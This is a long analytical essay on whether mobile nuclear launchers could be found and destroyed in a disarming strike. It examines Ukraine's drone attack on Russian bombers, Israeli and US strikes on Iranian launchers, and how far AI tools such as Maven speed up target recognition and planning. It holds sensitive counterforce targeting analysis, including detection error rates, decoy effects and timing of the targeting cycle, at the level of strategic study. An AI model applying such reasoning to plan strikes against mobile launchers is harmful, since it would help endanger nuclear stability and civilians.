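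The criticism of the Scud analogy is mostly sound. The Scud hunt shows how badly a search can go when it starts late and relies on aircraft, but it does not show that a search prepared over years would also fail. However, the flaws in the analogy do not prove that the United States could find Soviet mobile missiles, and the public evidence that it could is thin.

### How long an intelligence advantage lasts

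Opponents adapt fastest when they only have to change their procedures. Iraq increased its launch rate again within about four weeks. In the Vietnam War, American reconnaissance teams watching the Ho Chi Minh Trail, North Vietnam's supply route through Laos, could at first expect to stay up to six days. North Vietnamese troops learned how helicopters delivered the teams, and by 1969 the average stay was two days. Casualties rose from 39 percent per mission in 1967 to 50 percent in 1969, according to Rosenau.

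Changing equipment takes years. The Soviet Union sent its first Yankee-class missile submarines to patrol off the United States in the late 1960s, and it was a few years before the Delta class began to free it from the need to patrol there. Making submarines quiet took much longer. Cote (2000), in *The Third Battle*, dates the American "happy time" in hunting submarines from 1960 to 1980 and calls the next decade one of "acoustic parity". Long (2026), in *History, Strategy, and Technology*, thinks American dominance under the sea began to erode only at the very end of the Cold War, and then only modestly. The two accounts may differ because a navy's newest submarines can be quiet while many older, noisier ones remain in service.

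The side with an advantage may not know when the other side has discovered it. A spy ring inside the US Navy passed information to Moscow, and Cote thinks Soviet behaviour in the bastions reflected what Moscow had learned about the American threat. Long and Green describe another case, in which the United States found a weakness in Soviet communications that could have let it block launch orders. The Soviet Union eventually fixed the weakness.

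A single attack can also lead an opponent to hide better. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq pursued several ways of enriching uranium at once and used concealment, dispersal and decoys. The main American target list contained two nuclear sites when the 1991 war began and eight when it ended. American intelligence judged that five had been destroyed and two damaged, but inspectors later found that 21 facilities had been involved in the nuclear programme.

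An attacker would need to keep its advantage secret before a disarming strike, possibly for years. The advantage would not need to survive the opponent's response, because the strike would be over in hours. Long and Green stress that analysts have to watch mobile missiles continuously over a long period to learn where they go. During that time, a spy, a crashed drone or a routine change of codes could make much of what the analysts had learned useless.

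## Attacks on Iranian launchers and Russian bombers

In June 2025, Ukraine and Israel each attacked an opponent's strategic weapons after long secret preparation. Ukraine sent small drones against Russian bombers on 1 June, and on 13 June Israel began a twelve-day air campaign against Iran that included a hunt for mobile missile launchers. A longer war in 2026 exposed Iran's launchers to almost 40 more days of attack. None of the attackers was attempting a nuclear disarming strike. Ukraine wanted to stop cruise missile attacks on its cities, and Iran had no nuclear weapons. But the attackers had drones and sensors that the crews hunting Scuds in 1991 lacked, so the results are better evidence than the Scud hunt of what a modern military can find.

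### Ukraine's attack on the bomber bases

Ukraine's security service spent 18 months preparing the attack it called Spiderweb. According to The Kyiv Independent's *Destroyed Russian bombers seen in first satellite images after Ukrainian drone strike*, the service smuggled drones deep into Russia, hid them in wooden cabins on lorries and launched them by remote control. One target, Belaya air base in Siberia, is more than 4,000 km from Ukraine. Ukraine says it used 117 drones against at least five airfields, according to Fakti.bg, a Bulgarian news site.

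Russia's defence ministry admitted damage at two of the five bases and said its air defences had repelled the other attacks. This is consistent with the independent evidence in the Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks*, which places every aircraft known to have burned at Belaya or at Olenya, in the far north.

Ukraine said at first that it had hit 41 aircraft, but the satellite images and drone video used by The Insider's *Operation Spiderweb* and OSW, a Polish research centre, support a much lower number. The broadcaster RFE/RL's own count found 11 bombers hit, one of them perhaps only damaged, according to Ukrinform's *Operation Spiderweb*.

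| Count | Result |
|---|---|
| Ukraine's claim | 41 aircraft hit |
| Drone video, in The Insider | up to 23 aircraft hit |
| Satellite images, in The Insider | 15 aircraft destroyed |
| OSW | 12 bombers and a transport aircraft destroyed or damaged |
| Arms Control Association | 11 bombers and a transport aircraft |
| US officials | around 10 aircraft destroyed |

Drone video usually ends at impact, so it shows hits but not whether the aircraft burned. Satellite images show wrecks and scorch marks but can miss lighter damage, and crews soon clear the wrecks. Crews at Olenya had removed one by 4 June, according to The War Zone's *Confirmed Losses Of Russian Aircraft Mount After Ukrainian Drone Assault*.

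Ukraine said it had disabled 34 percent of the bombers that Russia uses to fire cruise missiles, while OSW puts the loss at nearly 10 percent of the bomber force's strike potential. Both percentages are consistent with a fleet of about 120 aircraft, so the two sources disagree about how many Ukraine hit. CSIS cites an estimate of up to 70 percent, but that is a share of only the bombers in working order and seems to be based on Ukraine's claim.

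The Tu-95MS matters most for nuclear purposes because it can reach the United States, while the Tu-22M3 has a shorter range. If Russia lost seven Tu-95MS, it lost about a tenth of its intercontinental bombers, judging by the 60 that Kristensen and Korda counted in January 2026. The attack did not hit the missiles and submarines that carry most of Russia's strategic warheads.

The bombers were not on nuclear alert, and many stood in the open. Militarnyi's *Satellite Images Confirm Four More Tu-22M3 Bombers Destroyed at Belaya Air Base* places three of the Tu-22M3s in hardened shelters, but a shelter without a roof or a closed door does little against a small drone. Ground alert would have helped less than it does against missiles, because drones launched from a lorry near the base may give almost no warning and a fuelled bomber beside the runway is easier to set on fire. Closed shelters and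 dispersal across more airfields would protect bombers better against drone attacks.

Attacking a whole nuclear force this way would be hard, because the discovery of one hidden team could expose the rest. If each team has a 95 percent chance of going unnoticed, the chance that 50 teams all go unnoticed is only about 8 percent. Ukraine could tolerate failure at three of five bases, but an attacker trying to disarm Russia could not. That attacker would also have to destroy launchers and submarines that do not stay at a known location for 18 months. Russia also now knows to search lorries near its bomber bases.

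### How Israel suppressed Iran's missiles

Iran kept most of its missiles in "missile cities", tunnel complexes too deep for Israel to destroy. In a war, launchers would drive out to firing positions nearby. But the crews stored warheads and missile bodies separately and needed time to assemble them, as the missile analyst Decker Eveleth explains in *The 12 Day War, Part II* (Hors d'Oeuvres of Battle, 2025).

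Israel's first attacks denied them that time. Israel had spent years gathering intelligence and had smuggled attack drones into Iran, according to CSIS. In 2024 Israeli aircraft had hit radars for Iran's best anti-aircraft missiles, and in the first hours of the 2025 war, aircraft and special forces attacked more of the air defences. Israel also killed many of the missile force's commanders, who had gathered in one bunker outside Tehran, apparently following their emergency plan. FPRI's *Shallow Ramparts* (2025) adds that Iran's early-warning radars and anti-aircraft batteries seem to have been poorly connected, which would have delayed any response to a fast attack.

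With Iran's air defences down, Israel could keep drones circling over the missile bases. Aircraft collapsed tunnel entrances in western Iran, trapping launchers inside, and attacked launchers that came out. Some aircraft followed launchers back to their missile stores, according to *Iran's Evolving Missile and Drone Threat* (Ruhe and Cicurel, 2026), a study for JINSA, an American institute that favours close military ties with Israel. The search was much easier than the one over Iraq in 1991 because the aircraft could watch a limited number of known tunnel entrances.

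Iran had reportedly planned to answer an attack with about 1,000 missiles. Its first salvo came 16 hours after the war began, and it fired about 200 missiles that night and the next morning. By the fourth day its salvos were down to about 30 missiles or fewer, and some had fewer than ten. It fired roughly 500 during the whole war.

Launcher losses explain only part of this decline. Iran's commanders had trouble reaching their units, and many undamaged launchers were stuck underground. Iran also had to rely more on bases farther east, which were harder for Israeli aircraft to reach, but fewer of its missiles had the range to hit Israel from there. Meanwhile, the share of missiles getting through Israel's defences rose from 8 to 16 percent, perhaps because interceptors were running short in some places. Iran was still firing when the ceasefire took effect.

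### Counting the launchers hit in 2025

Israel announced on 16 June 2025, three days into the campaign, that it had destroyed 120 launchers. CSIS puts this at a third of Iran's prewar force, which implies a total of about 360. Israel kept attacking launchers for another week, although the figure of 120 is often repeated as the result of the whole campaign.

Later estimates are much higher. Ruhe and Cicurel start from 480 medium-range missile launchers and estimate that Israel hit 293 and blocked access to another 92, leaving fewer than 100 in working order. According to Hvylya's summary of a *Foreign Affairs* article by Nicole Grajewski and Ankit Panda, Israel eliminated about half of an estimated 400 mobile launchers.

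There is little independent evidence for choosing between these numbers. Eveleth found damage at almost every missile base in Iran, sometimes only to tunnel entrances or maintenance buildings, but considered the number of launchers destroyed unclear. Satellite pictures can show a blocked tunnel but rarely show what happened to a vehicle that a drone attacked on a road. Videos of strikes help but can mislead, as they did in 1991.

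A later Israeli military statement also casts doubt on the highest estimate. In 2026 the military said it had destroyed about 200 launchers since June 2025 and made dozens more inoperable, according to Kurdistan24's *Israeli Strikes Halve Iran's Ballistic Missile Launchers, The New York Times Reports*. That is well below the 293 that Ruhe and Cicurel list as hit in the first war alone. Many of the launchers Israel hit may have been repairable, or the estimate may be too high. The public evidence supports only a rough estimate that Iran lost between a third and three fifths of its launchers and had more trapped.

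### The 2026 war

By February 2026, Iran had rebuilt its stock of medium-range missiles to about 2,000, close to the prewar level. Ruhe and Cicurel guessed that it had 200 to 260 launchers for them, after digging out the blocked ones and repairing or replacing up to a quarter of those Israel had hit. Israel put the total number of launchers at about 470, according to *US intelligence said to assess around half of Iran's missile launchers*, a Times of Israel report. The roughly 100 short-range launchers in older American estimates would account for less than half of the difference. Either Iran lost fewer launchers in 2025 than Ruhe and Cicurel assumed, or it rebuilt faster.

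The United States and Israel attacked Iran from 28 February until a ceasefire on 8 April. About six days into the war, the Israeli air force said it alone had destroyed more than 300 launchers, as the missile researcher Fabian Hoffmann reported for CEPA, a Washington think tank. On 11 March, however, Israel's chief of staff said the attacks had destroyed about a third of Iran's launchers and disabled another third, leaving about 160 of an estimated 500, according to The Algemeiner's *Iran Has One-Third of Its Missile Launchers Left, IDF Assesses* (2026). The two statements are hard to reconcile unless the air force counted disabled launchers as destroyed.

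The remaining launchers proved harder to eliminate. The Express Tribune's *Iran's missile launcher numbers hold steady despite US, Israeli strikes* (2026) reports that Israeli and Western estimates of launcher numbers barely changed during a week of intensive bombing. In March JINSA forecast that Iran might lose its ability to fire at Israel within days to a week. In early April Israel still thought 20 to 25 percent of the launchers were operational, and American intelligence thought about half were intact.

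Israel and the United States disagreed mainly about launchers buried in tunnels. Israel removed them from its count, while the United States kept them in, according to Israel Hayom (2026). By then both air forces were attacking bulldozers as well as tunnel entrances to stop the Iranians from digging their way out.

Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, said on 19 March that missile attacks on American forces had fallen by 90 percent, according to The Soufan Center (2026). If half the launchers were still intact two weeks later, that drop overstated Iran's launcher losses. Some launchers were inaccessible, and FDD's *Evaluating the Damage to Iran's Ballistic Missile Arsenal* (2026) says that Iran was also saving missiles and using drones instead.

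A month after the ceasefire, leaked American assessments were more favourable to Iran. The New Arab's *Despite Trump's claims, US intelligence says Iran retains 70% of missile arsenal* reports that Iran had kept about 70 percent of its mobile launchers and regained the use of 30 of its 33 missile sites along the Strait of Hormuz. Israel National News puts the launcher figure at 75 percent. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the American campaign, called the press reports inaccurate but gave no figure. FDD, which argues for further strikes, estimates that Iran lost about half its launchers.

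| Date | Whose count | Launchers |
|---|---|---|
| 16 June 2025 | Israel | 120 destroyed |
| End of the 2025 war | Ruhe and Cicurel | 293 of 480 hit, 92 blocked, fewer than 100 working |
| 11 March 2026 | Israel | about 160 of 500 working |
| Early April 2026 | Israel | 20–25% working |
| Early April 2026 | US intelligence | about 50% intact, including buried ones |
| May 2026 | US intelligence, as leaked | 70–75% retained |

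The ceasefire did not hold completely. Iran launched dozens of missiles at its neighbours in one week of early June, according to Al Arabiya's *Trump says Iran has '22 percent' of missiles left* (2026). Kasapoğlu of the Hudson Institute writes that Iran fired at Jordan on 30 August in response to American strikes on launchers on Larak Island. In November, Iran's Revolutionary Guard displayed a new launcher that it said could fire two liquid-fuelled missiles.

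The attacks did more lasting damage to Iran's factories. Lamson (2026), in *Iran Faces Severe Challenges to Rebuild Missile and Drone Production*, counts more than 40 ballistic missile industry sites targeted since 2024 and thinks any current production probably consists of assembling finished parts. Croucher (2026), in *How Iran can still build missiles*, cites a Western official's estimate of up to 50 new missiles a month, about half the prewar rate. Damage to factories matters in a long conventional war, but it doesn't stop a country from firing the weapons it already has.

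American officials estimated in November that Iran had between 1,500 and 2,500 missiles, but they had low confidence even in this range. Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intel Says Iran Still Has 2,500 Missiles* (2026) attributes this to the difficulty of tracking how many missiles are in storage or ready to launch. By then, the United States and Israel had watched Iran's missile force for years and fought two wars against it. An attacker planning a disarming strike would need a far more accurate count.

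### Would the same methods disarm a nuclear state?

CSIS treats the Israeli and Ukrainian attacks as a sign that nuclear forces will become less survivable. Hoffmann calls Israel's 2025 campaign arguably the first in which aircraft successfully hunted mobile launchers on a large scale. Both have a good case, because Israel did much better against mobile launchers than the coalition had in Iraq.

Israel still fell far short of disarming Iran. Suppose an attacker has an independent one-in-three chance of destroying each of a country's ten nuclear-armed launchers, the success rate implied by Israel's first claim. The chance of destroying all ten is about one in 59,000. By Ruhe and Cicurel's figures, Israel hit or blocked about 80 percent of the launchers. At that rate, the chance rises to about 11 percent, and on average two launchers survive. Israel also needed twelve days, during which Iran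 could keep firing.

The first 16 hours are the closest match to a disarming strike. Israel attacked by surprise, killed the commanders and quickly gained control of the air over much of western Iran. It may well have prevented a salvo of 1,000 missiles, but Iran still fired about 200 within the next day. Israel's missile defences are among the best in the world, but about 50 to 60 missiles still landed in Israel during the war. Israel chose not to intercept some of these, which landed in open ground. If one in ten of the missiles that landed had carried a nuclear warhead, there would have been five or six nuclear explosions.

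The attackers also had unusually good conditions. According to FPRI, a campaign like Israel's seems infeasible against China, and CSIS agrees that the United States could not count on controlling the air there. 38 North's *Eight Lessons for North Korea's Nuclear and Missile Forces* (2026) reports that the United States spent about a month moving ships and aircraft into the region for the 2026 war. A nuclear-armed opponent could use that time to disperse its launchers.

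38 North points out that outsiders do not know how Iran had divided its launchers between the field and its bunkers before the attacks, and that launchers hidden in the field have historically survived well, even when the enemy controlled the air. If most of the losses were near tunnel mouths, the campaign is weak evidence about Russian launchers that have dispersed into forests. It is more relevant to Chinese launchers if Wu is right that they would go to prepared underground sites in a crisis.

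An attacker with nuclear weapons could destroy some tunnels that Israel could only block. An attacker using conventional weapons would have to keep the entrances closed, and Iran reopened most of its sites within about a month of the ceasefire. A state prepared to wait, as China may be, could dig out its launchers and retaliate later. To prevent this, the attacker would have to keep aircraft over every entrance for as long as the launchers inside still worked.

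## Measured effects of AI on targeting and strike planning

American forces planned much of their 2026 air war against Iran with the Maven Smart System, software that uses AI to pick out possible targets and match weapons to them. They struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, yet near the end of the campaign American intelligence thought about half of Iran's missile launchers were still intact.

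AI speeds up three tasks in the targeting cycle: recognising objects in images, combining reports from many sensors, and choosing a weapon for each target. Researchers have published fairly good measurements of the first. Most figures for the other two come from officials and measure how fast staff work rather than how often they find a hidden launcher.

### Searching satellite pictures for launch sites

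Satellites collect far more images than people can review. In 2022 an executive of Maxar, a commercial satellite company, said that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. A neural network can review the images first and flag the few places an analyst should check.

In *Rapid broad area search and detection of Chinese surface-to-air missile sites* (2017), Marcum, Davis and colleagues measured how much time machine learning saves when searching satellite images. They searched about 88,640 square km of south-eastern China for surface-to-air missile sites. They trained a neural network on fewer than 100 Chinese examples and ran it on 19.6 million small squares of satellite imagery. Software then grouped the squares it flagged into about 2,100 candidate sites, which covered 0.15 percent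 of the area. Four people with no experience of analysing imagery checked the candidates in 42 minutes on average. A search by eye took 81 times as long, or about 57 hours, and was about as accurate.

These sites suit the method well because they typically have four to six launch pads in a ring around a command post, and the pads remain when the launchers drive away. Marcum and colleagues counted a place as a missile site even when no launcher was visible, because crews often move launchers between sites or store them nearby. The trial therefore measured how fast a computer can find places that a launcher might use. An attacker could use this method to list garrisons and firing positions, but would not know which were occupied.

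In *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites Using Spatial Fusion*, Cannaday, Davis and colleagues (2020) trained another network to recognise the launchers themselves. On labelled pictures, about half of which showed launchers, it detected 99.7 percent of the launchers and wrongly flagged 0.6 percent of the other pictures. Detection fell to 97.5 percent when the researchers added missiles and empty launch pads to the objects the network had to reject.

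Launchers are far rarer in real landscapes than in these test sets. Cannaday and colleagues calculate that a network with 99 percent accuracy would make 88,000 errors in 10,000 square km of imagery. At that rate, one pass over China, about 9.6 million square km, would produce about 84 million errors. In their own search, Cannaday and colleagues ran the launcher network only at places that another network had identified as likely missile sites.

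### Why most alerts would be false

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has 200 launchers among 1,000,000 similar vehicles. A network detects 99 percent of the launchers and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the other vehicles. It produces 198 correct alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so about one alert in six is correct.

Attacking each of these alerts with one warhead would take about 1,200 of the roughly 1,370 warheads on American submarine and land-based missiles, and most would fall on ordinary lorries. For nine in ten alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to drop to about 0.002 percent. Even then, the network would miss two launchers on average and, if each detection is independent, would have about a 13 percent chance of detecting all 200.

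People can remove many of the false alarms. The reviewers in the 2017 trial spent just over a second on each candidate, and at that speed one person could check 1,200 alerts in 24 minutes. But a launcher in traffic can't be recognised at a glance the way a ring of launch pads can. If two people each needed a minute per alert, checking all 1,200 would take 40 person-hours.

The alerts also go out of date as the vehicles move, so the attacker has to scan again. If the network's mistakes are random, scanning every half hour produces about 48,000 false alarms a day. If the same odd-looking lorries cause the false alarms each time, analysts only have to dismiss each lorry once, provided they can keep track of it.

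### Recognising vehicles in radar images

The example assumes that the network performs as well in the search area as it did in testing. Recent work on radar images, which an attacker would need at night or when there is cloud cover, gives strong reasons to doubt that assumption.

For more than 25 years, researchers have tested recognition software on MSTAR, a public set of radar images of ten types of military vehicle. Networks now classify about 99 percent of the images correctly. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) describes a test in which the centre of every image was blacked out and a network was trained on what remained. The network learned to recognise the ground around each vehicle and still identified the right vehicle 73 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing.

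A newer collection, *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), contains 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene and took nearly two years to build. Shaya repeated the test on it, first with scenes the network had seen in training and then with new ones. The table shows the percentage of vehicles the network identified correctly.

| Test | Whole picture | Vehicle only | Background only | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
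| MSTAR | 99.1% | 98.5% | 73.3% | 10% |
| ATRNet-STAR, familiar scenes | 90.8% | 87.3% | 63.3% | 2.5% |
| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | 22.8% | 30.8% | 6.9% | 2.5% |

For the last row, the network trained on images of vehicles on sandstone and bare soil and was tested on vehicles in a factory area, a city and woodland. It was more accurate when the images showed only the vehicle, so the background was reducing its accuracy. A larger model pretrained on about 180,000 radar images did no better, identifying 16.8 percent of the vehicles from whole images.

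Accuracy also fell as the radar's downward angle became steeper or shallower than in the nearest training pictures. It averaged 57 percent with a difference of 15 degrees, 39 percent with 30 degrees, and 26 percent with 45 degrees. Training on pictures from more angles didn't help when the total number of pictures stayed the same.

Shaya also tested an incomplete reference library. The network trained on pictures of 30 vehicle types from the test angle, but saw the other ten types only from an angle 45 degrees away. It correctly identified 9 percent of the test pictures of those ten and mistook about 90 percent for one of the 30 types it knew at that angle. An analyst would then receive the wrong vehicle name instead of a warning that the software was unsure. Shaya suggests sending an image to an analyst whenever the library has no picture from a similar angle.

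An attacker will probably have few good radar images of an opponent's newest launcher, and may train its target-recognition software on simulated ones. According to *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (2026), real vehicles may differ significantly from the 3D models used to produce such images.

A military could do better than these scores suggest. Telling 40 civilian vehicle models apart is probably harder than telling a very large missile launcher from other traffic, and an intelligence agency can collect training images in the country it is watching. But every picture in these tests had a vehicle in it, so the network did not have to find one. An attacker also cannot easily test its software on launchers in hiding places it has not found.

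### Decoys and camouflage

Changing the background can fool such software. Shaya cites an experiment by Geng and colleagues in which accuracy on MSTAR fell to between 50 and 60 percent when they swapped the ground around the test vehicles. In another, Belloni and colleagues removed the background from a trained network's test pictures, and accuracy fell from 98 to 33 percent, almost as far as when they hid the vehicle itself.

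These researchers edited images, which is easier than hiding a real launcher under a net. Still, the results suggest that a crew might confuse a poorly trained network by parking somewhere unusual. The attacker could partly counter this by training the network on the vehicle alone. Camouflage would also have to deal with shadows, since a network in another experiment Shaya cites identified 77 percent of MSTAR vehicles from their radar shadows.

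Decoys are a harder problem for the attacker than ordinary false alarms because the defender designs them to set off the alarm. In the example with 200 launchers, a second, independent check with the same error rates as the first would reduce the 1,200 alerts to 196 launchers and one false alarm. But if the defender adds 200 decoys that look exactly like launchers to both sensors, about 196 of those would also pass, and half of the remaining alerts would be false. Making the software better at recognising launchers would not help, because it would also flag more of the decoys. The attacker would need a sensor that measures something the decoys don't imitate.

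### Combining reports from many sensors

Reports from a second sensor have to be matched to those from the first, and analysts used to do this largely by hand. Drew Cukor, the first director of the Pentagon's Project Maven, which produced the Maven Smart System, said in 2026 that staff had spent about 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. If software did all the gathering, the same staff would have more than 30 times as much time for analysis.

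Maven puts reports from drones, radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map. The version at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to CSIS. Sean Batir, a former technical head of Maven at the agency that analyses American satellite imagery, says language models can also find patterns over time in thousands of detections. Such a pattern might be a convoy that always stops at the same tunnel.

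Cannaday and colleagues tested combining evidence in a simpler case. Their first neural network searched about 90,000 square km and listed 354 candidate sites, including all 16 known missile sites. The researchers then looked for launch pads, missiles and launchers at each candidate. Combining these clues reduced the error rate by more than 85 percent without losing any of the 16 sites. All the clues came from satellite pictures, so the experiment did not test whether software can match a radar echo to a radio signal picked up ten minutes later. A launcher on the road also has no ring of pads around it, although its escort vehicles could provide a similar clue.

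Bracken (2020), in *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles*, argues that no single type of sensor will be enough to track launchers. He expects attackers to combine frequent, brief contacts from drones, satellites, security cameras, mobile phones and hacked computers, and thinks they will need AI to direct the search and interpret the results. Loss (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, the Final Piece to the Counterforce Puzzle?*, concludes that image recognition would bring only marginal gains, because leaders could never be certain it had found every weapon.

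Bracken and Loss disagree less than they seem to. Tracking could improve greatly, as Bracken argues, and still not become good enough for a disarming strike, as Loss argues. Neither measured how often a combined system would lose track of a launcher, which an attacker would need to know.

### Matching weapons to targets with Maven

Once staff have confirmed a target, Maven can rank the aircraft and other weapons that could strike it, using factors such as time, distance and fuel. A user can then order the strike and watch the result in the same program. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, says this used to take eight or nine systems, and people had to move detections from one to another.

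In the 2023–2024 Scarlet Dragon exercises, run by the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000, according to an assessment quoted by CSIS. However, this compares an exercise with a real war.

An officer from the corps told C4ISRNET in 2024 that passing on a target now took less than a minute. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), which the article cites, describes the ultimate goal as helping a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. The U.S. Department of War describes a more recent exercise in which an artillery unit received targeting data through Maven while practising the rapid deployment of a rocket launcher from a transport aircraft.

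In the first 24 hours of the Iran war, the United States struck more than 1,000 targets with Maven's help. CSIS says this is ten times what was possible before Maven existed. CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) puts the total by 6 April at more than 13,000 targets, or about 340 a day. The first-day figure is about three times that average, but it followed weeks of visible preparation, so it reflects advance planning as well as speed.

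Other claims are harder to interpret. According to DefenseScoop, Admiral Cooper said that AI could cut work from hours or days to seconds, while humans still made the final decisions. An anonymous official told the writer of a book on Maven that image recognition had made targeting ten times faster and that language models had made it another five times faster. Together, these gains would make targeting 50 times faster, but CSIS, which repeats the claim, does not say which steps the official meant.

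The Pentagon has also published figures on its staff's use of AI. Staff used 20 billion tokens, the fragments of text that language models process, each day during the war, according to Breaking Defense. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that Maven had more than 100,000 users by September. Wide use suggests that staff find the system helpful, but usage figures do not measure whether they choose the right targets.

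### How much a faster cycle shrinks the search area

Saving time matters most against targets that move. Suppose a government orders a strike just before a satellite's next pass, when the newest picture is 30 minutes old. Analysts take 60 minutes to find the launcher in the picture, planners take another 30 to assign a missile, and the missile flies for 14. When the warhead arrives, the launcher's position in the picture is 134 minutes old, and a launcher driving at 40 km/h could be 89 km away.

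If AI cuts the time for analysis and planning by 90%, the two steps take nine minutes and the total falls from 134 minutes to 53. The launcher could then be at most 35 km away. The area of uncertainty is proportional to the square of the total time, so it shrinks by a factor of (134/53)², or about six.

The table extends the example to other cases. The last column uses Li's method for a barrage on average Chinese roads.

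| Age of picture | Analysis and planning | Flight | Total | Warheads per launcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 min | 90 min | 14 min | 134 min | about 720 |
| 30 min | 9 min | 14 min | 53 min | about 110 |
| 30 min | none | 14 min | 44 min | about 77 |
| 5 min | 90 min | 14 min | 109 min | about 475 |
| 5 min | 9 min | 14 min | 28 min | about 31 |

After the first improvement, the wait between satellite passes and the missile's flight account for 44 of the 53 minutes. Even a fiftyfold gain in analysis and planning would save only another seven minutes. More satellites would shorten the wait, and firing from a submarine closer to the target could shorten the flight, but software can do little about either delay. The benefit of faster planning also depends on having recent images, which are of limited use if staff then need 90 minutes to act on them.

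False alarms can use up the time that AI saves. Waiting for another satellite pass to confirm a doubtful alert can add up to 30 minutes, more than three times as long as analysis and planning now take. The example also leaves out the time a president would need to decide.

A short targeting cycle matters less against a parked launcher, because a position that is two hours old is still good if the launcher hasn't moved. The attacker's main problem is finding the launcher, which depends on sensors and recognition software, not on planning speed.

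### Mistakes in real operations

On the first day of the Iran war, a strike destroyed a primary school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them students. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a report that American investigators had found the United States responsible. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) describes how the strike added to concern about AI targeting. But the finding of American responsibility does not show whether AI contributed to the mistake, since outdated records or human error could have had the same result.

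Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, found no evidence that early American use of Maven in Somalia reduced harm to civilians. Harm increased after the United States introduced the system. The timing alone does not show that Maven caused the increase, but it is a reason to doubt that faster or more automated targeting is necessarily more accurate.

The clearest case of an AI error reaching a military operation occurred in the spring of 2026, when an American intelligence report stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*). Armed Americans prepared to board the ship, and military aircraft were already in the air. One source said the report had "almost started a war". Shortly before the operation, officials looked into the report and called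 off the boarding after finding that an analyst at a special operations command had written it with the help of a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo.

The story comes from four anonymous sources who spoke to CNN, and Central Command did not immediately comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Biddle's *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (2026), an Intercept article that drew more attention to the case, relies on CNN's account.

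The incident was a mistake in target identification, though it did not involve missile launchers or a warning of attack. An operation based on the false report was already under way before anyone checked its source. Officials had only one ship to consider and still caught the error late. In a disarming strike, they would have to check hundreds of identifications in much less time. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* argues that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendation, which is harder when the system is meant to save them time.

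### From a bombing campaign to a single strike

China has 475 launchers for intercontinental missiles, including its silos, so a force that can hit 1,000 targets in a day can plan enough strikes for a nuclear war with China. The number of targets a staff can process is therefore no longer much of an obstacle. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes Steven Feldstein, a former American official, as saying that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Many of the target types on CENTCOM's list, such as headquarters buildings, cannot move, so the total is weak evidence of how well the United States finds mobile targets.

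A long campaign also gives the attacker many chances at the same target. If an attacker had a 5 percent chance of destroying a particular launcher on any one day, it would have an 86 percent chance of destroying it within 38 days. A disarming strike would have only the first day, and in practice only the first hour or so.

The published totals cover only what the attackers hit. Calculating a detection rate would also require knowing how many launchers Iran had and where they were each day, and American and Israeli estimates still differed widely after the war. Peacetime tests against a nuclear force would not establish the wartime rate, because crews may hide better in a war.

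Software errors matter more in a single disarming strike than in a war that lasts weeks. If a network fails to recognise a new camouflage net, it may miss every launcher under one. In a longer war, staff can notice the problem, label new pictures and retrain the network, but an attacker attempting a disarming strike might not discover it until the surviving launchers fire their missiles.

Scharre and Depp (2026) write in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that the Pentagon's AI work prioritizes planning, intelligence analysis and office work over nuclear operations. This offers an opponent limited reassurance, because software that finds conventional missile launchers could also help find nuclear ones.

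## Arguments about what more advanced AI could do

Today's AI tools mostly speed up analysis and planning. Forecasts of greater danger are based on the assumption that future AI will also do much of the research and engineering behind new sensors and weapons. Nobody can test these forecasts yet, so their reliability depends on their premises.

In May and June 2017, the RAND Corporation held three workshops, each with 15 to 19 participants, on how AI might affect nuclear deterrence by 2040. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) sorts the participants' views into three camps. "Complacents" thought that data were too scarce and decoys too good for AI to find an opponent's launchers. "Alarmists" thought that AI might succeed, or that an opponent's belief in its success would be dangerous enough by itself. "Subversionists" stressed how easily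 an opponent could trick the AI. In one workshop, a group of mainly nuclear specialists concluded that AI could track the launchers. A group that included a prominent expert on AI-generated fakes disagreed, because it considered most learning systems inherently open to manipulation.

RAND's own model suggested that better recognition software would not be enough. Even if the attacker knew a mobile launcher's position when firing, destroying it would take three 475-kiloton warheads or five 100-kiloton ones after a ten-minute flight. One or two nuclear cruise missiles could do it from close range, and conventional weapons might if their flight lasted only a few minutes. The attacker would therefore have to move weapons close to the launchers, which would alarm the opponent. Geist and Lohn thought a system that nearly worked might be more dangerous than one that did, because an opponent who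 feared it might fire first.

### The case for danger

Govind Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* is the most detailed argument that AI could make a disarming strike possible. Pimpale, a researcher at an American think tank, sets his scenario between 2032 and 2038. He assumes that either the United States or China has a large lead in AI, and that AI does most programming and routine office work but is not necessarily superintelligent. Part of this timetable already looks slow, because he expects AI to handle multi-day software tasks in the early 2030s, and models in late 2026 can often complete work that would take a skilled person a day or more.

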